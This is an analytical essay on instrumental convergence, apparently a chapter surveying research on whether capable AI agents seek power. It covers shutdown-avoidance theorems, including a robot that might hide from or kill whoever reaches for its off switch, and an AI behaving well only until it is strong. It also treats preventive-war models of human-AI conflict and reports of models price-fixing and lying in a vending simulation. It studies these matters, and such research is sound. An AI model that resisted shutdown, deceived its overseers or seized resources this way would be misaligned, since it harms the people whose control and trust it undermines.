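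Suppose the agent wants to build a library in one region and doesn't care what happens to a valley in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need some resources at first but never runs them down, and yields something extra. For example, a solar panel eventually produces more energy than it took to make. If the agent can take a cheap lunch in the valley using only resources it has to spare, doing so never makes it worse off. So at least one of its best plans takes something from the valley.

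They then prove the stronger result that if the valley's resources would let the agent build a better library than it could without them, every one of its best plans takes something from the valley. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the valley. Suppose the library is worth 100 to the agent without the valley's resources and 130 with them. If the state of the valley can change the value to the agent by at most 20, the agent will still take something from the valley, but the theorem no longer guarantees this if the valley could matter by 40.

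The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, but they show what must be true for the valley to be safe. Either the agent must lose more than it gains by taking the valley's resources, or it must care enough about the valley. Retaliation and the hope of a reward from unseen judges are ways to meet the first condition. Space contains far more energy than the valley, but that alone doesn't protect the valley, because the agent could take both.

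However, the theorems guarantee only that the agent does something in the valley that brings it resources, and buying timber from the villagers would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree with Hall and Waser about trade as long as it brings the agent more than force would. They doubt that trade would still bring more than force to a machine much more powerful than all of humanity.

In a second, less gentle example from their paper, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit for energy, which destroys it permanently, or use energy to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough zeros, it burns every digit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it burns each digit or makes it a one, again with at most one exception. Anyone living in either kind of region who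 liked a particular mixture of ones and zeros would lose it.

The inhabitants lose their pattern because it is made of the same digits that the agent uses as fuel. In reality, an agent's power over things harms people to the extent that they depend on those things. The farmers, for example, depended on the land that a superintelligence wanted for solar panels. An agent that wants to mine a distant asteroid might not affect people at all.

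The model also makes the agent's task easier than it would be in reality. The agent knows the effects of all its actions, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The model treats other agents only as part of the environment, whose reactions the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system with limited abilities might never find the plan their ideal agent would choose.

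### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, considered all the rewards that an agent might be pursuing and asked which actions would be best for most of them. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and discounts later rewards by a factor like δ. They assume it always finds the best route.

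In a simplified example, a robot can either press its off switch, which leaves it off for good, or go through a door into a corridor with three rooms. It can enter one room and stay there for good. We don't know what the robot values, so we assume that each state is equally likely to give it the highest reward.

If the robot's δ is 0, it considers only the next state, which is either being off or being in the corridor, and it is equally likely to prefer either. If its δ is close to 1, its brief time in the corridor hardly matters, and it compares being off with the best of the three rooms. Being off is then the best option only one time in four, or one time in 100 if there are 99 rooms. A more patient robot is therefore much more likely to stay on.

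The argument doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. A patient robot that values being off at 10 and the three rooms at 3, 2 and 1 would press the switch to turn itself off. But these four values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them, or three-quarters, a room gets the 10 and the robot would stay on.

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with a similar structure, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that in the original paper's example, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown when the agent maximises its average reward over time.

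Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V(s) is the total discounted reward from following the best route from s, then

power of s = average of (1 − δ)/δ × [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average covers all the rewards that the agent might have. The formula leaves out the present reward because the agent can no longer change it. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. Power in this sense can simply mean having a choice of rooms.

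Being switched off matters so much because nobody turns the robot back on. The theorem about which action is best applies to choices where taking one option rules out the states that the other would have reached. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power can differ by at most 1 − δ, which is 0.01 when δ = 0.99. A patient agent may therefore strongly resist a permanent loss of options while caring little about a loss it can quickly undo.

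The robot is alone in its building, so the theorem doesn't show whether staying on would lead it to harm anyone. If a person were about to press the switch, the robot could stay on by making itself useful, hiding, or killing the person. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They leave open how well results about perfect planners apply to systems that learn from experience.

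### Whether real agents would choose like this

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing power would be useful to an AI is far from enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI could likewise find power useful without wanting it enough to sacrifice humanity. He thinks the theorem about shutdown mainly helps to answer a different question, which is whether people could easily stop an AI that already had catastrophic aims.

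He also doubts that counting states is a good way to predict behaviour. Suppose pressing the robot's off switch sends it to "Dreamland", a set of 100 connected rooms it can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. A patient robot with random rewards would press the switch about 97 percent of the time, because the best of 100 rooms usually beats the best of three. If AI systems behaved like this, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But a sensible robot would probably see that the sheep-counting rooms are all much the same, so their number wouldn't matter.

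A defender of the theorem could reply that we should count rooms separately only if the agent is likely to care about the difference between them. That seems right, but then we need to know something about the agent's goals, and the theorem seemed to make this unnecessary.

Thorstad's other objection concerns the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor the training of an AI assigns values at random.

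Training can still go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such failures to become less common as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, though what it says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. The objection is still good, because whether an AI would seize power depends on the goals it actually acquires, and most possible goals may never arise.

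Even random goals may not favour power as reliably as Bostrom expected. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. If she compares any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, however, Gallow finds three biases:

1. She favours options that leave less to chance.
2. She tends to preserve her present desires.
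3. She favours choices that give her more choices later.

Choosing a holiday illustrates the first bias. Someone with random tastes might love or hate any particular town, but a mystery trip to one of ten towns will usually seem middling in advance. A known town is therefore more likely to be either their favourite or least favourite option. The second bias arises because an agent whose desires changed would later make choices that its present self likes less. The third appears if Sia can take the one prize available today or wait and choose from 99 others tomorrow. Today's prize is her favourite only about one time in 100, so she usually waits.

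These biases don't clearly favour killing people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but people might respond unpredictably to an attack. People also present other agents with new decisions, so Sia might have fewer choices without them. She doesn't have a general bias towards staying alive either. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices.

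A commenter on Gallow's essay objects that comparing plans in pairs can hide what most of the best plans have in common. Suppose a carpenter has ten equally promising plans, of which one starts with sawing and nine start with buying better tools. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be better, but the best of the ten starts with buying tools nine times out of ten. Gallow replies that plans involving new technology may also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter seems right that the result about pairs doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Gallow's third bias supports it when resources give an agent more choices.

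Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that Gallow's negative results also depend on random desires, so they may not apply to systems people have trained for particular purposes. They also report Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. Its drive to preserve its goals would then work against its drive to become more capable.

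### How far power makes an agent predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks when we can predict that an agent with unknown goals will choose power. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of odds between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If that option also gives the agent more control in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent will almost certainly take it, even at a small risk.

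This provides some support for Omohundro's drives. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, as it would if it died, but it can also do other things. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

Suppose four outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions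 and predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose.

The prediction is firmer for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because such power would let it achieve almost any goal. The agent would be tempted to take power unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require it to give up a lot. In a world with many powerful parties, seeking power is riskier and may rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life, so we can predict much less from Tarsney's results. The shopkeeper's bribe also became less attractive when she was likely to fail.

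In Tarsney's account, one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping that another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other, one of them can be sure of getting his choice only if the others can't prevent it. Humans and an AI that wants to turn their farmland into paperclips would be in a similar position.

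Tarsney's agents care about the final outcome, however long it takes to reach, so power can be useful to them even if it takes time to gain. An agent with a short-term goal would have little use for power that came after the goal had ended.

### Agents without long-term goals

If long-term goals make power attractive, developers could try to build agents without such goals. Elliott Thornley and others hope that these agents would not seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson replies that impatience would make a powerful agent take more now.

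Thornley's hope is reasonable when power takes a long time to pay off. The shopkeeper needs ten weeks of higher earnings to recover the bribe. If she cares equally about the next nine weeks and not at all about anything after that, she won't pay the bribe. An agent with a low δ also has less reason to resist replacement. At δ = 0.5, cutting the risk of replacement from 40 percent to 1 percent raises the value of its future income from about 1.4 to 2.0. It would pay at most about 0.55 for this, compared with 48 for the patient agent.

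But even a gain as small as 0.55 might be enough to make an agent resist shutdown if it could do so simply by ignoring an instruction. A short goal horizon doesn't remove the incentive if the shutdown comes before the deadline. An agent that cares only about finishing a job by this evening has no reason to resist being switched off later tonight, but it may resist being switched off at noon.

Thompson's reply concerns an agent that already has power, so it doesn't need to invest in getting it. Bales and colleagues note that people may hand control to AI systems because they are useful, as when an army lets one direct its drones. An agent could therefore become powerful without ever having sought power. In Thompson's model of a superintelligence that nobody can punish or escape, payoffs of 10, 4 and 1 meant that it would take everything if its δ was below about 0.67. The table combines this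 with the shopkeeper's threshold of 0.91:

| δ | Pays 5 now to raise later payoffs from 1 to 1.5 | Takes everything if already dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 0.80 | No | No |
| 0.95 | Yes | No |

With these payoffs, Thornley is right that lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.80 removes the reason to seek control, and Thompson is right that lowering it further to 0.50 makes a dominant agent take everything. An agent at 0.80 does neither, but developers couldn't rely on a safe middle range. If gaining control meant giving up 1 unit of payoff instead of 5, agents would seek it at any δ above 0.67, and the safe range would disappear.

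More patience wouldn't necessarily help either. A dominant agent with a good enough use for the land held back only once δ reached about 0.98, so an agent at 0.95 would accept a loss to gain control and then take everything. A short-sighted agent would at least not accept that loss, but its developers would have to make sure that nobody gave it control.

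## How growth in capability can upset a peaceful arrangement

An agent that holds back because an attack would probably fail has less reason to hold back as it grows stronger. Its neighbours can foresee this, and they may act before it has harmed anyone. Political scientists have studied this problem among states, which have no higher authority to make the strong keep their promises.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational sides fight, since war wastes lives and resources and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Expecting to gain more than it loses therefore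 doesn't fully explain why a side fights, since a settlement could give it the same gain without the losses.

Talks can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. If both were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Talks can also fail because of the commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. The repeated dealings that kept the merchants honest don't help here, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

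### When one side is growing

An agent's growth raises the risk of *preventive war*, in which one side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause this and several other kinds of war. A simple model can combine Powell's assumption that war destroys a fixed share of what the sides are fighting over with Fearon's assumption that the rising side dictates terms once it is stronger.

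Suppose an old village and a new one share a lake whose yearly catch is worth 1. A war would destroy a share d of the catch for good, and the winner would keep the rest. The old village would win a war this year with probability p. The new village is growing, so from next year the old village would win only with probability p′. If it attacks now, it can expect

p(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it keeps the peace, the most that the new village can offer it this year is the whole catch. From next year, the new village will offer just enough to stop it fighting, which is p′(1 − d) a year. Peace is therefore worth at most

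1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The old village attacks if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − d)(p − δp′) > 1 − δ.

Suppose d = 0.2, p = 0.7 and p′ = 0.3. At δ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.44 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so there is peace. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.34 and the right-hand side is 0.1, so the old village attacks. It attacks at any δ above about 0.58.

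The merchants stayed honest because they were patient. But the old village will lose most of its future income if it does nothing, so the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight. Both villages would prefer a permanent deal that gave the old one 0.6 a year and the new one 0.4, since war would give them only 0.56 and 0.24 on average. But nothing would stop the new village from breaking the deal next year. War can break out even if neither side misjudges the other or enjoys conquest. Fearon stresses that the declining side needn't expect an attack either, since it fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

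Fearon finds traces of this reasoning in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But those leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, so Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war but was not its only cause.

Peace is easier to keep when power shifts gradually. Suppose the old village's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over eight years, by 0.05 a year. At δ = 0.9, the new village can keep the peace by giving the old village 92 percent of the catch in the first year, 88 percent in the second, and less each year after that, until the old village's share is down to 24 percent. When the whole fall came at once, even 100 percent of one year's catch was not enough.

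Whether the two sides fight also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's own calculation, the declining side makes them and keeps whatever the two save by avoiding war. Very patient sides then fight only if the declining side's chance of winning falls by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the catch that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the catch, this threshold is 0.25, so a sudden fall of 0.4 would still lead to war, but a fall of 0.2 would not.

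Powell adds that peace can fail even without a shift in power if guarding it takes a lot of resources. Suppose two equal villages split a yearly catch of 1, and each must use 0.15 of it on guards. Each keeps 0.35 a year. War would give each an even chance of getting 0.8 a year, or 0.4 on average, with no more need for guards. People who must watch a capable AI day and night might make a similar calculation, and watching it could take more resources as it became more capable.

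### Waiting until strong

The growing side has the opposite incentive. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict rising states will keep the peace so that their power can grow. If the new village attacks this year, it can expect 0.24 a year. If it hands over this year's entire catch and waits, it can keep 0.76 a year from then on. At δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 2.4 and waiting is worth 6.8. The village would give up its whole catch for up to ten years to reach 0.76 a year, and for up to 114 years at δ = 0.99.

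A very patient village could therefore behave generously for a century without caring about its neighbour. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, it may be doing what best serves its goal for now, without deceiving anyone.

This makes good conduct hard to interpret. Imagine a bank that wants to know whether a trainee would be honest if left alone with the vault. An honest trainee leaves the till alone, but so does a thief who is waiting for the vault. Let π be the chance that the trainee is honest before the bank has seen any of her work, and let a and b be the chances that an honest trainee and a thief would have a clean record. Once the bank has seen a clean record, the chance that she is honest is

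πa/[πa + (1 − π)b].

If a and b are equal, this is π, and the bank has learned nothing about what she would do with the vault. Suppose instead that π is 0.5, an honest trainee never steals, and an impatient thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing each month. After 20 months without a theft, the chance that she is honest is 89 percent. If the thief is patient and has only a 0.1 percent chance of stealing each month, the same record raises the chance that she is honest to only 50.5 percent.

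The record is still useful, since it rules out most impatient thieves and is good evidence of how the trainee will behave at the till next month. But defenders of the first claim expect capable agents to plan further ahead. If they are right, the more capable an agent is, the less informative its good behaviour while weak, because it would behave in much the same way whether it cared about people or was only waiting until it was stronger.

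Some rising powers go to war while they are still weak. Monteiro and Debs give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples, and they criticize earlier theories for not explaining how a state's growth depends on the international economy around it. This matters for AI because people can limit or stop an AI's growth. An AI that expects to be replaced next year is the declining side, even if AI in general is progressing quickly. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning now and none later, then at δ = 0.9 an attack is worth 2.4 to it, while the most that people could offer this year is 1.

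The threat of replacement could therefore provoke the conduct that people fear, but while the AI was still weak enough to stop. The threat also makes good conduct more informative. A trainee who is leaving tomorrow gains nothing by waiting for access to the vault, so if she leaves an unwatched till alone, she is probably honest. The same goes for an AI that behaves well when it believes that it could succeed at misbehaving and won't get a better opportunity.

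### Bargaining between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He uses "war" to mean any large, sustained and violent conflict, whether humans are fighting one system, many copies of it or an organised group of different systems. He expects AI's power to grow because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems will increasingly help to improve AI.

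Sudden changes are the most worrying, since the villages could bargain their way through a gradual one. Goldstein's evidence for sudden changes is that models trained with more computing power have abruptly begun to pass certain tests. But he argues elsewhere in the paper that test scores can't easily be converted into a chance of military victory, so a jump in a score may reflect only a small gain in power. AI that improved itself faster and faster would be a stronger reason to expect a shift too large to bargain over.

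Some bargains would shift the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in two likely disputes between humans and AI. Letting an AI improve itself would give it more bargaining power in the next negotiation, while an off switch would give people more. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

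Growth in small steps may not upset a peaceful arrangement. Powell reports Fearon's proof that two sides bargaining over land that makes its owner stronger will never fight if small pieces of land bring only small changes in strength. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side does no worse by agreeing than by fighting. In Powell's version, where war destroys a share d of the whole, war becomes certain only if some piece of land shifts the odds of winning by at least d/(1 − d). The result suggests that humans and AI could bargain over self-improvement in small instalments, provided that no instalment turned out to be much larger than expected. It gives no reason to think that humans would like the eventual outcome.

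Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought a war, the internal workings of AI systems are hard to understand, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better, which would reduce bluffing and false confidence but wouldn't solve the commitment problem. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Accurate forecasts of AI progress might likewise convince people that they were in the old village's position.

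Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, or spare each other's civilians, because each side expects the other to respect the same limit. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be in our cities. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to defend.

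The remedy that follows most directly from the model is a limit on how fast AI becomes more capable, including a ban on AI systems improving AI. Fearon observes that a rising side may have a selfish reason to accept such a limit. With the same numbers and δ = 0.9, the old village has no reason to attack if its chance of winning falls by no more than about 6 percentage points in a year. The new village is better off growing at that pace than being attacked this year. European powers once similarly expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. An AI that wanted to grow could therefore have a good reason to grow slowly, as long as people could check its pace and were still strong enough for their reaction to matter.

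Goldstein doesn't apply his model to an AI vastly stronger than humanity, because a side that would lose almost nothing in a war has no reason to bargain. A commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* expects such an AI and compares it to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison doesn't refute Goldstein's argument about weaker systems, but if such an AI is coming, people who foresee it have a motive for preventive war while they can still win.

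The growth of AI could also upset peace between human states, even before a superintelligence exists. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, another forum essay, argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to build one, mainly because the rival couldn't make a believable promise about how it would use its new power.

### Rights that make peace pay

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have proposed a way to make peace more valuable to both sides. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with today's law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it at will, and an AI with goals of its own would want to prevent this. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

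| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by humans can simply mean switching the AIs off. Like the merchants in a single exchange, both sides choose the hostile move and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect the worst.

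A right not to be deleted could prevent AIs from rebelling, but whether it would work depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose the right guaranteed AIs 1,500 even when humans exploited them, and left the humans with 3,500. The AIs would then obey, since rebelling would bring them only 1,000. But if exploiting AIs that didn't resist brought humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of it to prevent a rebellion. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, and AIs that were left alone would attack. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives to AIs comes out of the humans' share.

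Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already do. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner would leave no court in which the loser could sue. But a court could enforce a trade, such as an AI selling a vaccine design in return for computing time. Both sides would gain from each such trade, and they would lose all future trades if they went to war.

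In the table, attacking a peaceful side brings 2,000 more than peace does, so future trade must be worth more than 2,000 to each side for peace to hold. This means more than 200 per period at δ = 0.9 but only 20 at δ = 0.99, so patience again favours peace, as it did for the merchants. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Even with enough trade, each side must trust the other to want peace.

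One objection is that humans would enforce these rights only while they were strong enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither side can promise not to destroy the courts, but reply that trade makes both sides richer, which gives humans less reason to strike first against a growing AI. That depends on whether humans could keep their share of the gains. In the village model at δ = 0.9, attacking was worth 5.6 to the declining side and peace at most 3.16. An extra 0.25 from trade every year, for ever, would be enough for that side to keep the peace. But an AI that can dictate terms after the shift can also set prices, so humans might keep only the first year's gain. To prevent an attack, that gain would have to be worth about 2.4 times everything the two sides now share.

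The rights could even speed up the shift. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI uses its earnings to buy computing power. If trade doubled what humans had and quadrupled what AIs had, humans would be richer but more likely to lose a war.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, which they expect to be the most common kind for some time. They hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable long after that. As with the horses, comparative advantage may not be enough once AI can replace that work cheaply. They also argue that law can survive changes in power because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. AIs that traded with one another might want to keep the courts open for their own benefit. But courts can protect one group's property and not another's. American colonists enforced contracts among themselves while taking Native Americans' land.

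Rights would probably work better with a limit on growth. Suppose the humans' chance of winning fell only from 0.7 to 0.6 in a year, instead of to 0.3. At δ = 0.9, a first-year gain of 0.28 would be enough to keep them from attacking, even if the AI took all the later gains from trade. They would need another gain like this before each further drop, and after enough drops they would be too weak to insist on one.

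## How present AI agents treat others

The first claim is a prediction about agents far more capable than any that exist, but present AI systems offer a partial test of it. If the claim is right, present systems should harm others less as they become more capable or take on longer tasks. Most of the experiments use games like the merchants' exchange. In the rest, AI agents run simulated businesses or write software alongside other agents.

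### Reasoning and cooperation

In 2024, developers began to release *reasoning models*, language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. These models are better at mathematics and planning, so if the first claim is right, they should also be better at recognizing the long-term value of cooperation.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. Four players each receive 100 points and either keep them or put them in a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Each contribution therefore gives 50 points to every player, including the contributor. Players end up with 200 points each if everyone contributes and 100 if no one does, but whatever the others do, a player earns 50 more by keeping the points.

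OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only a third. They then compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning:

| Developer and models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
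| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99% | 93% |

A single round is a poor test of the second premise, because the theory predicts that a selfish player will keep its points however patient it is. But Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. They didn't tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, but after each round they told them that they would play again with the same group. Groups of GPT-4o nearly always contributed and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of o1, which calculates more carefully, contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o then began to contribute less.

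Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. None of the four models without built-in reasoning ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

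However, another reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, contributed more on average when it reasoned longer. Its average rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest, although 30 percent of its contributions at that setting were 5 tokens or fewer. That last result comes from a single run.

Neither study told the models what to aim for, so a reasoning model may have treated the game as an exam question. The textbook answer for a single round is to contribute nothing. DeepSeek-V3 kept its points 77 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round game but never gave 5 tokens or fewer in the longer one, so the set-up clearly matters a lot. These games are mainly about withholding help, since a player who keeps its own points takes nothing from anyone. In a separate test, Li and Shirado showed the models one player taking points from another. GPT-4o gave up points to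 punish the taker 98 percent of the time and o1 59 percent, which suggests that o1 was also less willing to defend a victim.

### Newer models in repeated games

Later tests don't show a steady decline in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, against one another and against fixed strategies. Its prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Anna and Ben's, and the models were told it would last ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time on average in single-round games.

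Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. The models scored fairly similarly in games that required coordination or thinking several steps ahead. Models with similar strategic skill therefore treated their partners very differently, as the orthogonality thesis would allow.

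There is some evidence for the first claim within each developer's range. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. But behavior in the last round suggests that cooperative models may cooperate for quite different reasons. An agent that shows only restraint should cheat in that round, as in the merchants' known final month. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like such an agent, cooperating 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth.

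Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that it didn't apply the reasoning about last rounds. Its developer may also have trained it to be agreeable in conversation, and the habit could have carried over to the game. Cooperative models were no less demanding when bargaining over money, so their cooperation doesn't seem to reflect a general concern for the other player.

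*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games to find out what would make selfish agents cooperate. In single rounds, all six chose the selfish option, whether they were reasoning models or not. The researchers then added arrangements such as binding contracts to the games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two honest players earn 2 each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat who meets an honest player earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a cheat must pay the other player 2. Honesty is then better whatever the other player does, because it always earns 2 and cheating always earns 1. A cheat who meets an honest player keeps only 1 of the 3, and when both cheat, their payments cancel out.

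Contracts and neutral mediators, to whom players could delegate their decisions, worked best. Repeated play worked less well when partners kept changing, even though the models could see how each new partner had behaved before. When the researchers simulated competition in which higher-earning models became more common, the arrangements produced even more cooperation. Most of the models' explanations appealed at least partly to their own payoffs. These results support the second premise in settings where institutions make honesty profitable. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The four models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

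### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests AI agents on a much longer task. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. According to TechFeed, one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and is scored only on the final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

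Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulation, organised a price-fixing cartel among competitors that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

A cartel depends on the same kind of cooperation that kept Anna and Ben honest. Suppose two sellers pay $1 a bottle and share 100 customers a day. If both charge $3, each earns $100 a day. If one drops its price to $2.50, it takes all the customers and earns $150 that day. The other then matches the price, and each earns $75 a day from then on. With T = 150, R = 100 and P = 75, the threshold for δ is 50/75, or about 0.67. Sellers more patient than this can keep their promise, and every customer pays 50 cents more than if both charged $2.50. Restraint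 between capable agents can therefore harm other people, and patience makes that restraint easier to sustain.

The later tests show no steady trend. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had all used deceptive or power-seeking tactics, such as lying about refunds or using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of the tactics it lists, Opus 4.8 used only price-fixing, and less often. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, which the post attributes to memory limits rather than to honesty. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning, so its working memory filled up sooner and it had to condense its records more than twice as often. At a lower setting it earned more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

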